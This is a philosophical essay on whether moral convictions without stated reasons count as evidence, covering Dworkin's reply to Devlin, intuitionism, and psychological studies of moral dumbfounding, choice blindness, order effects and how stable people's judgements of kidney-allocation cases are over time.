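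The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1966) replied in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals*, which he later reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously*. He thought Devlin's more important argument was about democracy. According to this argument, legislators sometimes have to decide whether a practice is immoral. Science cannot settle the question and they may no longer defer to a church, so they should follow the moral convictions of the great majority. Bassham (2012), in *Legislating Morality*, thinks it a stretch to attribute this argument to Devlin. Dworkin accepted the argument's assumptions for the sake of discussion and objected that Devlin had misunderstood what a moral conviction is.

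An anthropologist can describe the morality of Nazi Germany and mean only the attitudes people there displayed. But we also use "moral position" to contrast a view with prejudice, personal distaste or an arbitrary stand. Dworkin imagined a man who intends to vote against a homosexual candidate because he considers homosexuality deeply immoral. You disagree, and he cannot change your mind, but he may still try to persuade you that his view is a moral position. If he succeeds, you may still think him a puritan or a crank. But you will accept that he, unlike someone voting out of spite, has a right to vote as he does, because people are entitled to vote on their convictions.

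To persuade you, he has to give a reason. He need not produce a moral principle, since few people could. It is enough to point to something about homosexuality that makes him regard it as immoral. But Dworkin thought that some answers would not do. If the voter says that homosexuals are not "real men", he is looking down on people for a trait they cannot help, which is prejudice. If he says that they make him sick, he has reported an emotion. A moral position is supposed to justify an emotion, and when someone has a violent reaction that he cannot account for, we call it a phobia or an obsession. He might claim that homosexual acts weaken the body. This is false, and so implausible that he would not accept such poor evidence on any other subject, so Dworkin classed it as rationalisation. Finally, he might say that everybody knows homosexuality is a sin. Then he is parroting other people.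 He may have learned his reasons from others, but they have to be his own. (How far anyone may take a moral view on someone else's word is a separate dispute, about moral testimony.)

Elsewhere in *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin drew a related distinction between two ways a group can agree. Churchgoers may think that a man should take off his hat in church only because that is the practice, which Dworkin called a conventional morality. They may also think that he should not lie, and would think so even if most people lied, which he called a concurrent morality. A count of opinions would look the same for both, although each person has a reason independent of what the others do only when the morality is concurrent.

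### Sincerity and consistency

Suppose the voter says that homosexuality is wrong because the Bible condemns it. Dworkin did not rule out this answer. It presupposes that whatever the Bible condemns is wrong, even if the voter has never put it that way, so you can ask whether he really believes that. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* gives the example of a speaker who has never read the Bible, rarely goes to church and does not generally think scripture is binding, so his reason fails because it is insincere.

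A sincere person can also be mistaken about what he believes, so Dworkin added a test of consistency. Our voter goes to church every Sunday, but he doesn't object to unmarried couples sleeping together, though he agrees that the Bible condemns this too. When asked what the difference is, he says that sex before marriage is now common and widely accepted. A genuine exception to his principle would follow from another moral view he holds, and this one presupposes that wrong acts become right once enough people do them. If he doesn't believe this and has no other reason to offer, he doesn't really believe that whatever the Bible condemns is wrong, and he has lost his reason for condemning homosexuality. He could become consistent by saying that he now condemns the unmarried couples too, though you might suspect that he was only trying to win the argument.

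Nobody could have detected the voter's inconsistency without his stated reason. His two verdicts, that homosexuality is "wrong" and that sex before marriage is "acceptable", do not contradict each other, since many principles condemn one and permit the other.

The reasons for a conviction also limit what it covers. In a postscript on pornography, Dworkin observed that some good reasons for condemning sadism, such as the pain it causes, do not apply to reading about it. Anyone who wants to ban books about sadism needs a further reason.

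Dworkin thought a legislator should examine the arguments that appear in newspapers, speeches and letters from constituents, rather than question passengers on the bus, and set aside those that are prejudices, rationalisations or appeals to principles that the public plainly does not hold. He believed that the supposed moral consensus against homosexuality would not survive this scrutiny. Devlin's "idea of what counts as the community's morality" shocked him. Dworkin denied that his legislator would be imposing refined opinions on everyone else, because the community itself holds that prejudice is no ground for restricting someone's freedom. He conceded that legislators would have to rely on their own understanding of prejudice, and that one who shared the popular view was unlikely to find fault with it.

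When Devlin published his lectures as a book in 1965, he admitted that he had perhaps emphasised feeling too much and reasoning too little. He accepted that a legislator could ignore irrational beliefs, such as the belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. Dworkin took these to be the only beliefs Devlin would exclude.

Bassham objects that Dworkin's reply still permits laws against harmless conduct so long as they come from genuine moral convictions. A majority with a consistent and sincerely held theology could pass every test. He prefers Joel Feinberg and Andrew Altman's answer that individual rights restrict what a majority may do even on its best convictions. The objection is sound, and it shows that the tests are modest, since they are meant to establish only that someone holds a moral position, which may still be false. Scholars have never settled who won the wider debate about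 law and morals. In *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, Lacey (2022) reports that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought that H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's chief opponent, had won outright, but well over half of the contributors to an anniversary issue in 2013 thought that Devlin had come out ahead.

### Natural and constructive models

The essay on Devlin is about what citizens can ask of one another. In *Justice and Rights*, another chapter of *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin discussed the role of convictions in moral theory. He used Rawls's reflective equilibrium as his example and described two models of it.

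On the natural model, moral principles exist whether or not anyone has discovered them, and our convictions are clues to what they are. Being sure that slavery is unjust is a kind of observation. The theorist is like a naturalist who works out the shape of an extinct animal from a few of its bones. On the constructive model, the theorist is more like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that fits them best, whether or not such an animal ever existed. On this model, people who act on particular convictions are responsible for fitting them into a coherent set of principles, especially if they hold power over others.

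The natural and constructive models differ on what to do with a conviction that no acceptable principle supports. Imagine a housing official who feels certain that one family should go to the top of the waiting list, but who can find no principle favouring them that she would apply to everybody else. On the natural model, she can keep her conviction and assume that a principle will be found, as an astronomer keeps a clear observation that no theory yet explains. On the constructive model, she must not act on it, because officials must not make decisions in the name of justice that they cannot account for, even if they have to sacrifice some of their convictions. Dworkin thought this demand made sense whether or not there is a moral reality to observe, because the people an official governs need to know what principles she is applying to them.

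The contrast with science is a little too sharp, since astronomers also discard observations when they suspect the telescope is faulty. The constructive model is also about when someone may *act* on a conviction. The official could reasonably think that the family probably deserves to go first, that her strong sense of this is some evidence for it, and that she still should not move them up the list.

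### Making a case

Dworkin went further in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he argued that a moral claim can never simply be true, with nothing more to explain it, as a physical fact might be. If the brother's lie was wrong, something made it wrong, and another lie that was the same in every other respect could not have been innocent. Supporting a moral judgement therefore means making a case for it from other moral considerations, each of which needs a case in turn. He rejected the idea that moral facts cause people's convictions in the way that a cat on a mat causes someone to see it.

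Dworkin also denied that anyone can assess morality from outside it. A sceptic might argue that there are no moral facts in the world and therefore no moral truths. Dworkin replied that this argument depends on a view about what would have to exist for people to have obligations, and that this view is itself moral. If he was right, we can meet Brandt's demand for the credentials of our convictions only with more moral argument.

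Even if there is always something that makes a wrong act wrong, a person can have good reason to believe that an act is wrong without knowing what that something is. The stranger who has heard only that a sensible friend condemned the lie is in this position. A conviction can also be evidence even if, as Dworkin holds, moral facts do not cause convictions. Chloe may have reacted to the brother's condescension, and Dev to the broken promise, even if neither said so. If the best case against the lie rests on these features, and people tend to condemn acts that have them, then a bare "wrong" is a sign that such a case exists. We would still want to ask what Chloe and Dev had noticed, as we would ask a worried-looking doctor what she had seen.

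### The argument in steps

Dworkin himself was discussing which views deserve respect as moral positions. To reach a conclusion about evidence from his tests, we would need an argument like this:

1. Prejudice, disgust and imitation can produce the same verdict as a moral position, and people can hold it just as firmly.
2. A conviction that comes only from prejudice, disgust or imitation is no evidence that what it condemns is wrong.
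3. Nobody can tell whether a conviction has such a source unless its holder gives reasons and accepts what they imply.
4. If nobody can tell whether a conviction has such a source, it is no evidence.
5. So a conviction is no evidence until its holder gives reasons and accepts what they imply.

The first premise is hard to deny. Harvard Political Review compares two people who would both say in a survey that abortion should be banned, one because they believe life begins at conception and the other because they believe women are fit only for housework and pregnancy.

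Dworkin's second test is more doubtful, at least when applied to emotion. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is robbing Jim's owner. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, for a reason he sincerely accepts, but when he gets the chance he cannot do it, and only his feeling for Jim stops him. Jonathan Bennett, in a 1974 essay on Huck's conscience, used the episode to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. Huck's sympathy responded to something that mattered, even though he had no argument for it and would have failed the test.

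The same story raises a difficulty for the first test. Dworkin defined prejudice as a judgement that takes account of "considerations our conventions exclude". Huck's neighbours had no convention that excluded considering a man's race. By their standards, the belief that Huck should betray Jim was a moral position, and the feeling that stopped him was a weakness. To get the right answer, we have to apply our own conventions to Huck's town, and we need some reason for thinking them better than his neighbours'.

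### Where reasons stop

The third premise requires a conviction to come with reasons, but reasons have to stop somewhere. If Anna says that the lie was wrong because it deceived the sister, someone can ask why deceiving her was wrong, and then ask the same about her answer. Her reasons might go on for ever, though no one could give them all. They might also return to something she has already said, or end in a claim she has no reason for. If she is allowed to end in such a claim, it is unclear why she can't end with "the lie was wrong".

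In 1966 Dworkin accepted that a moral position need not always rest on a further reason. Most people think it wrong to cause unnecessary suffering but could not say why, and he agreed that it would be absurd to deny that this is a moral position. But he distinguished believing that something is self-evident from merely lacking a reason for it. Someone who calls an act wrong in itself is making a positive claim that its wrongness does not depend on its effects, God's commands or anything else of the kind. Others can check this claim against the person's other beliefs. Most of us recognise only a few very general grounds of wrongness, such as harm or a broken obligation, so we would call it arbitrary to say that swimming is wrong in itself. Dworkin thought that few people who despised homosexuals would claim that their view needed no reason, because their own standards would make the view arbitrary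 too.

By the time of *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin preferred to let the reasons be circular, provided that the circle included everything the person valued. This view is open to the credibility objection that Brandt raised against reflective equilibrium.

Intuitionists hold that we can know some moral truths without inferring them from others, so they do not require a reason for every moral conviction. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, help others and not harm them. He called these duties prima facie because each can give way to a weightier one. Ross held that someone mature enough who thinks carefully about the claim that promises create such a duty will see that it is true and needs no proof. He thought children come to see this as they mature, as they do with the axioms of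 arithmetic, so it need not be obvious to everyone at first sight.

Robert Audi restated the idea in *The Good in the Right* (2004). He called a proposition self-evident if it is true and adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Such a proposition need not be obvious, and people who understand it can still doubt it. Audi also thought a person could both see that something is true and have an argument for it. Anna could find it self-evident that promises bind and then discover a theory that explains why, which would give her a second reason for believing it.

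This answers the regress if there are self-evident moral truths, but it supports bare verdicts less than it seems to, because Ross thought that only general claims about prima facie duties were self-evident. He regarded judgements about what a person ought to do in an actual situation, where several duties conflict, as fallible opinions. The brother had a duty not to deceive his sister and a duty not to hurt her. Ross could say that each duty was self-evident, but he could not say the same of the verdict that the lie was wrong. Dworkin's and Ross's views are therefore closer than their reputations suggest, since both would want Dev to mention the promise.

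### People who cannot say why

A rule that discounts convictions without reasons favours people who are good at giving reasons. Barristers would satisfy it more often than most people, and native speakers more often than people using a second language, though their moral judgement may be no better.

Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because a professor there kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an investigator asked why she had left. She was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office turned down her claim. The phrase "sexual harassment" came into use only when women campaigning over cases like hers needed a name for such treatment. Wood was right that she had been wronged, but she lacked the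 words that would have let an official recognise it.

Dworkin tried to keep his test within ordinary people's reach by asking for a feature of the act, not a theory. Wood could have said what the professor did, so a patient listener might have got such a feature from Wood. The harm came from asking once, on a form, and treating the first answer as final. But some people would still have nothing to say, however patiently they were asked. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone runs out of reasons but keeps the judgement. Some inarticulate people seem to be good judges of character or of cruelty. If a dumbfounded person is one of them, the third premise is false, because we could find out that she is a good judge from how her past judgements turned out as the facts emerged. We would have to rely on other moral judgements to say that they had turned out well.

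### Trusting how things seem

Michael Huemer rejects the fourth premise. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he defends a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism, which holds that if something seems true to someone, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. We already treat perception this way, since a woman who seems to see a cat may believe there is a cat without first proving that her eyes work. Huemer argues that intellectual appearances deserve the same treatment. It seems to most people that enjoyment is better than suffering, and they may believe it until they have a reason to doubt it. He adds that his critics cannot avoid relying on appearances, since they reject his principle because of how things seem to them.

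Huemer's principle puts the burden of proof on the doubter, because the voter's view has some justification until someone finds a prejudice behind it. Under Dworkin's tests, the voter has to defend his view before it has any standing.

But a seeming can itself come from a bad belief. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her, and her belief makes his blank expression look angry when she meets him. It would be odd if she could cite his angry look in support of the belief that produced it. Similarly, a man who grew up despising homosexuals may find that their conduct simply seems wrong to him. Huemer can say that the man's justification disappears once he learns where the appearance came from. But many people never learn this, and until they do, the principle implies that they have some justification for a prejudice.

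The principle also covers only the person to whom something seems true. If the lie seems wrong to Anna, she may be justified in believing that it is wrong. A stranger who reads her verdict has only her report, and needs some reason to think that her impressions are reliable.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended the fourth premise in *Moral Intuitionism Meets Empirical Psychology* (2006). He defined a moral intuition as a strong moral belief formed immediately, without inference. He argued that beliefs need independent confirmation when the believer has a stake in the matter, when people disagree, when emotion clouds their judgement, when circumstances encourage illusions, or when the belief has a disreputable source. Moral beliefs are prone to all of these. People care how moral questions are answered, often argue about them, and give different answers when a problem is reworded without changing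 its content. He concluded that nobody who knows this can be justified in holding a moral intuition without further support.

A chemist who knows that many of her thermometers are faulty should not trust whichever one she picks up. Even if it happens to work, she has to check it against something. The argument is that moral intuitions need checking for the same reason. Intuitionists reply that some intuitions are more reliable than others. People disagree about abortion but hardly at all about whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and an intuition of the second sort may need no checking. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that we have to *know* that an intuition belongs to the reliable sort, and that this knowledge is itself a kind of confirmation.

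It is not obvious what could confirm a moral intuition. The chemist can use boiling water as a check. Someone who doubts an intuition about lying can compare it with her other intuitions and with principles, but those come from the same source as the intuition she doubts. Confirmation also differs from the reasons Dworkin asks for. The voter who quotes the Bible has given a reason but confirmed nothing, while a judge with a long record of being right would have confirmation even if she never explained her judgements.

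Even if we accept Sinnott-Armstrong's doubts, the fourth premise is too strong. Suppose that half of the people who might judge an act are careful, and give the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. The other half repeat what their parents told them, and call the act wrong 90 per cent of the time whether it is or not. A stranger hears one person say "wrong" and has no idea which half he belongs to. Then:

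P("wrong" | the act is wrong) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

P("wrong" | the act is not wrong) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The verdict is about 1.5 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it is not, so it is weak evidence. If the stranger knew that the speaker was careful, this ratio would be 0.8 to 0.2, or four. If only one person in ten were careful, it would fall to about 1.07. A verdict from an unknown source is much weaker evidence, but it is still some evidence if careful people are right more often than not. Brandt would say that nobody has shown that they are. If they were right only half the time, the ratio would be one however many of them there were.

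So the conclusion should be weaker than step 5. A conviction without reasons can have some weight, and reasons help a listener decide whether to give it more or less. How much they help depends on whether careful people give noticeably different reasons, when asked, from people who merely repeat what they have heard.

### Thought experiments as arguments

Both sides so far have assumed that philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence, and have argued about whether they should. Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), reject that assumption. They claim that the philosophers who devised famous thought experiments argued for their verdicts, and that later readers remember only the verdicts.

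Deutsch's main example comes from the theory of knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a case in which Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but Gettier held that it is not knowledge. Gettier gives a reason in the same sentence, though philosophers often describe the case as an appeal to intuition. His reason is that the belief is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith does not know, while Smith based the belief on a count of the coins in the pocket of a man he wrongly expected to be hired.

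Cappelen looked for signs that philosophers rely on intuitions, such as treating a verdict as needing no support, and reported that he could not find them in the texts. One of his cases from ethics is Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), which asks the reader to imagine waking up attached to an unconscious violinist. The violinist's admirers have kidnapped the reader because he will die without the use of the reader's kidneys for nine months. Thomson asks whether the reader may unplug herself, then argues that a right to life does not include a right to whatever one needs to live, and in particular does not include the use of another person's body. Readers can apply this argument to pregnancy, and they can dispute it.

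The texts give mixed evidence. Thomson also expects her reader to find the demand to stay attached outrageous, and takes this reaction as a sign that something is wrong with the anti-abortion argument she is attacking. That looks very much like using a reaction as evidence. David Chalmers, in a 2014 reply to Cappelen, defended a minimal notion of intuition on which a philosopher appeals to one whenever her claim has some justification that does not come from inference, and it is hard to believe that no philosopher ever does that. The regress also returns here, because someone who accepts that a right to life does not include the use of another's kidneys may be relying on an intuition to support that premise instead of the verdict. Deutsch calls this the relocation problem, and answers that philosophers can argue for such premises too.

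Even if Cappelen and Deutsch are wrong about some texts, their reading affects what a poll about the violinist could establish. Suppose nine in ten people said the reader must stay attached to him. Someone who thought Thomson's case rested on a common reaction would have to reconsider it, but someone who thought it rested on her claim about rights would ask the majority what right the violinist has to another person's kidneys before changing their own mind.

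## Whether people know their reasons and keep their judgements

Dworkin's tests depend on the assumption that the reason someone gives for a moral view has something to do with why he holds it. Researchers who collect verdicts without reasons assume that a person who calls the brother's lie wrong today would also call it wrong next week. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, and both are less reliable than they seem.

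### Moral dumbfounding

Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. No journal published the results, which circulated as a manuscript and as a Lund University report, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). According to the summary in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard three stories. One was about whether to steal to save a loved one's life, and the researchers expected students to weigh the pros and cons calmly. The other two involved incest and cannibalism, written so that nobody came to harm. The researchers also asked students to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their souls. In these cases they expected students to object strongly without being able to say why.

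In the incest story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which brings them closer. When a student condemned them, the interviewer argued back. Students mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception, or said the pair would be hurt, although the story rules this out. Many ended by saying they could not explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt told The Believer (2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

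Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report from the manuscript that 20 per cent of the students at first said that what the siblings did was OK, and that 32 per cent said so by the end. The other 68 per cent went on condemning the siblings, but they include any students who still had a reason, so the figure does not measure how many were dumbfounded. McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, notes that the manuscript does not report how many students were classed as dumbfounded, or which response counted as dumbfounding.

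Royzman and colleagues suspected that most students had never believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them.

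The researchers then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team had, and 21 of them condemned the siblings. These 21 could pick reasons from a list of five kinds of harm, add their own, or say that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and said that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". No student changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Seventeen had therefore contradicted themselves by dropping their reasons, and when the interviewer pointed this out, they all agreed that they should not have done so. Most explained that they had felt pressed to, or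 had assumed they had to answer as if no harm was possible.

Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 undergraduates three times over a semester to count those who really had no reasons. They set aside anyone who expected harm, and anyone who thought it wrong to break a moral norm for fun even if nobody is harmed. That left 14 students, four of whom had condemned the siblings. When an interviewer asked these four about the inconsistency, one withdrew her verdict and another gave up the view that harmless acts are acceptable. A third said that by "not OK" he had only meant that the prevailing norm forbids the act, and that he did not disapprove himself. The fourth kept condemning the siblings without resolving the conflict, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. The third student's answer should worry anyone who builds datasets, because a survey would have recorded his descriptive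 claim as a normative one.

### Having a reason and being moved by it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected to this count. Before the final interviews the number was four in 53, which is significantly more than zero. An interviewer who points out people's inconsistencies puts them under social pressure too. They also argued that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. A student may condemn the siblings first and infer afterwards that someone must get hurt. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in some cases, though they think the students sincerely believed there would be harm.

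McHugh and colleagues therefore tightened the conditions for crediting someone with a reason. In their first study, participants had to mention the reason unprompted and also endorse it when the researchers offered it. The second study also checked whether participants applied their reasons about harm consistently in other situations. Few participants met all these conditions, and both studies found evidence of dumbfounding. Dworkin similarly demanded that the voter give a reason and accept what it implies, so his test may exclude many more people than the bigots he had in mind.

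The rate of dumbfounding depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier set of studies by McHugh's group, people interviewed about four scenarios admitted having no reason 17 per cent of the time and made unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong", 9 per cent of the time. In a computer task, 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted having no reason. These figures rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted unsupported declarations in written answers. In *Just wrong?*, the group later gave a standard version of the task to 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and found dumbfounding in all three samples.

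Scholars disagree about whether saying "it's just wrong" counts as failing to give a reason. Royzman and colleagues found that students who wrote such things tended to think that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it is harmless. Dworkin holds that someone who calls an act wrong in itself has taken a position that others can test. McHugh's group treats the same words as a sign that the person has run out of reasons, and this difference in classification explains part of the gap between the group's rates and one in 53.

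Dumbfounding therefore seems to occur, but at a rate below 68 per cent. Most people would endorse a reason for their judgement if someone offered it. The studies cannot show whether that reason produced the judgement, because the researchers did not control what caused the judgement.

### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness come closer to doing so. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of them, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other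 one.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate, on a paper survey attached to a clipboard, how far they agreed with statements about general moral principles or current controversies. When participants turned the page over, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers. Two statements were reversed for each participant, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the reversals. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes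 earlier.

More than one laboratory has found choice blindness. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report that it has been replicated in several domains, though they think many questions about it remain open.

Hall's participants did not necessarily make their reasons up. Most people can see reasons for and against monitoring e-mail. A participant who thinks she answered "permitted" may give the reasons on that side, which she had believed all along but thought were outweighed. She is wrong about which reasons decided her original answer. The experiment is just as much a problem for those who prefer verdicts without reasons. If people will defend either answer within minutes, at least some of the answers on the original survey did not express a conviction.

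### What an after-the-fact reason is worth

If experimenters secretly changed Ben's verdict on the lie to "acceptable", he might explain that the truth would have hurt the sister and done no good. We would learn no more from this about why he judged as he did than we learn from his talk of her savings. But the savings and the hurt are both real considerations, and Anna would have to answer the point about the hurt no matter who raised it or why. Reasons found after a judgement can still support it, just as a proof worked out after a mathematician guesses the theorem is still a proof.

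These experiments weaken stated reasons as evidence of what caused a judgement, but not as arguments for it. This matters for the argument built on Dworkin's tests, which used people's reasons to identify where their convictions came from. A prejudiced man can apparently find respectable reasons for his view without lying. If people who repeat what their parents told them give reasons as fluently as careful people do, a fluent reason should not change a listener's view of which kind of person is speaking.

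A person's failure to give a reason also reveals little, since Royzman's students withheld reasons they had. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh et al., 2023) found that people may also give fewer reasons when they have something else to keep in mind. If a tired annotator leaves the box for reasons blank, that could mean very little. Checking whether someone applies the same reason to the next case is more informative, because that is harder to improvise.

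### Order effects among philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training keeps people's moral judgements steady. They gave several hundred professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, pairs of well-known cases such as the runaway trolley and the footbridge. The order in which people read the cases changed their judgements, and the effect was about as large for philosophers as for the others. Order also influenced whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to cause harm as a means to an end than as a side effect.

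In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment, were no less susceptible.

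Nobody thinks the order in which a reader sees the cases matters morally. The result about principles is probably the more troubling one for reflective equilibrium. If the order affects both a philosopher's judgements and the principle she then adopts, the two may fit together well because they share a source of error. If all of a dataset's annotators saw the items in the same order, their errors would be in the same direction, and adding annotators would not cancel them out. Shuffling the order for each annotator would at least prevent this shared bias.

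### Asking the same person again

Order experiments usually compare different people. To find out whether one person keeps to a judgement, researchers have to ask her again. Rawls's stability condition doesn't require this, because it concerns agreement among judges. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same acts in trolley-style dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and some ratings changed. But a rating can change by a point without crossing from "wrong" to "acceptable", so a forced choice gives a clearer measure of whether someone has kept to her judgement.

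Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs in ten sessions over two weeks. For controversial pairs, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The samples were small, with fewer than 50 people each.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). It described each hypothetical patient by eight features: child dependants, years of life gained, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, hours able to work, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients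 in a new random order each time. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = (number of times the person gave their more common answer) / (number of times they saw the pair).

On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of a person's answers to a pair differed from the answer they gave more often, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would differ from their more common answer only about 35 per cent of the time, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual choice. The rate on the least stable pairs was therefore more than half of what guessing would produce.

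People's judgements were more stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split. Judgements were also less stable among people who relied on more of the features. Slower answers were slightly less stable, perhaps because people took longer over pairs they found hard.

Some apparent disagreement between people may be wavering of this kind. In 14 kidney choices that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) took from an earlier study, about 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. That is within the range of rates at which a single person departs from their own usual answer, though the figures come from different pairs, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Researchers who ask each person only once can't tell whether a minority answer reflects disagreement or wavering.

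### Models of people who change their minds

Keswani and colleagues also examined whether the pattern behind a person's answers changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from different sessions predict that person's choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. For any two sessions,

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

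The result is 0.6 if two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and 1 if their predictions are identical.

Even a person whose priorities never changed would get somewhat different models from session to session, because each model comes from only 60 partly erratic answers. That may be one reason why people with unstable answers usually had unstable models too. But the models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were (a weak correlation of −0.12). Noise of this sort should make the first and second sessions differ as much as the first and fifth, so there was probably some real drift, though not much in two weeks.

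The researchers next trained neural networks to predict individual people's choices, training on 80 per cent of each person's answers and testing on the rest. They compared 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with 153 for whom both were relatively unstable. One type of network, which scores each patient and predicts the choice from the two scores, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. Its error rates differed by only 5 percentage points between the two groups, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

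Some of this error comes from people's own inconsistency. If someone departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a model that always predicted their usual answer would still be wrong a fifth of the time. For the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as time passed. Networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors on questions further in time from the training questions, and the trend for the second session fell just short of statistical significance. A model of such a person might therefore become less accurate over a month, but the study lasted only days and cannot show by how much. Its participants were also members of the public choosing between imaginary patients, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

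### Noise or learning

The effect on verdicts as evidence is easy to calculate. Take the careful judge whose "wrong" was four times as likely if the act was wrong as if it was not. That assumed she always gives the answer she has settled on. If she instead gives the opposite answer a fifth of the time, then:

P("wrong" | the act is wrong) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

P("wrong" | the act is not wrong) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

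The ratio falls from four to about 2.1. Asking her on five occasions and keeping the more common answer would raise it to about 3.3, provided that her slips were independent. A single verdict on a hard case is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, but a researcher can recover much of the loss by asking again. Repetition helps only with random slips, however. A man who repeats what his parents told him may give the same answer every time, so his consistency is not evidence that he is right.

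Some changes are also improvements. Researchers who asked Anna about the ninety-year-old novelist before and after she withdrew her judgement would score her as unstable, and averaging her answers would mix her considered view with one she has rejected. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. These people may have learned what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest. In the first case a model should follow their later answers, and in the second it should probably follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone cannot show which happened, and that future studies need to ask people for their reasons.

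The same group had already done so on a small scale in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewing twenty people about who should receive a kidney and why. The interviewees gave the same features different weights, followed different procedures and used shortcuts to simplify hard comparisons. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence because they wanted to know more about the patients. A model that adds up features with fixed weights may fit such people's choices fairly well but still misdescribe how they decide. For example, someone might rule out any patient with a violent past before considering anything else.

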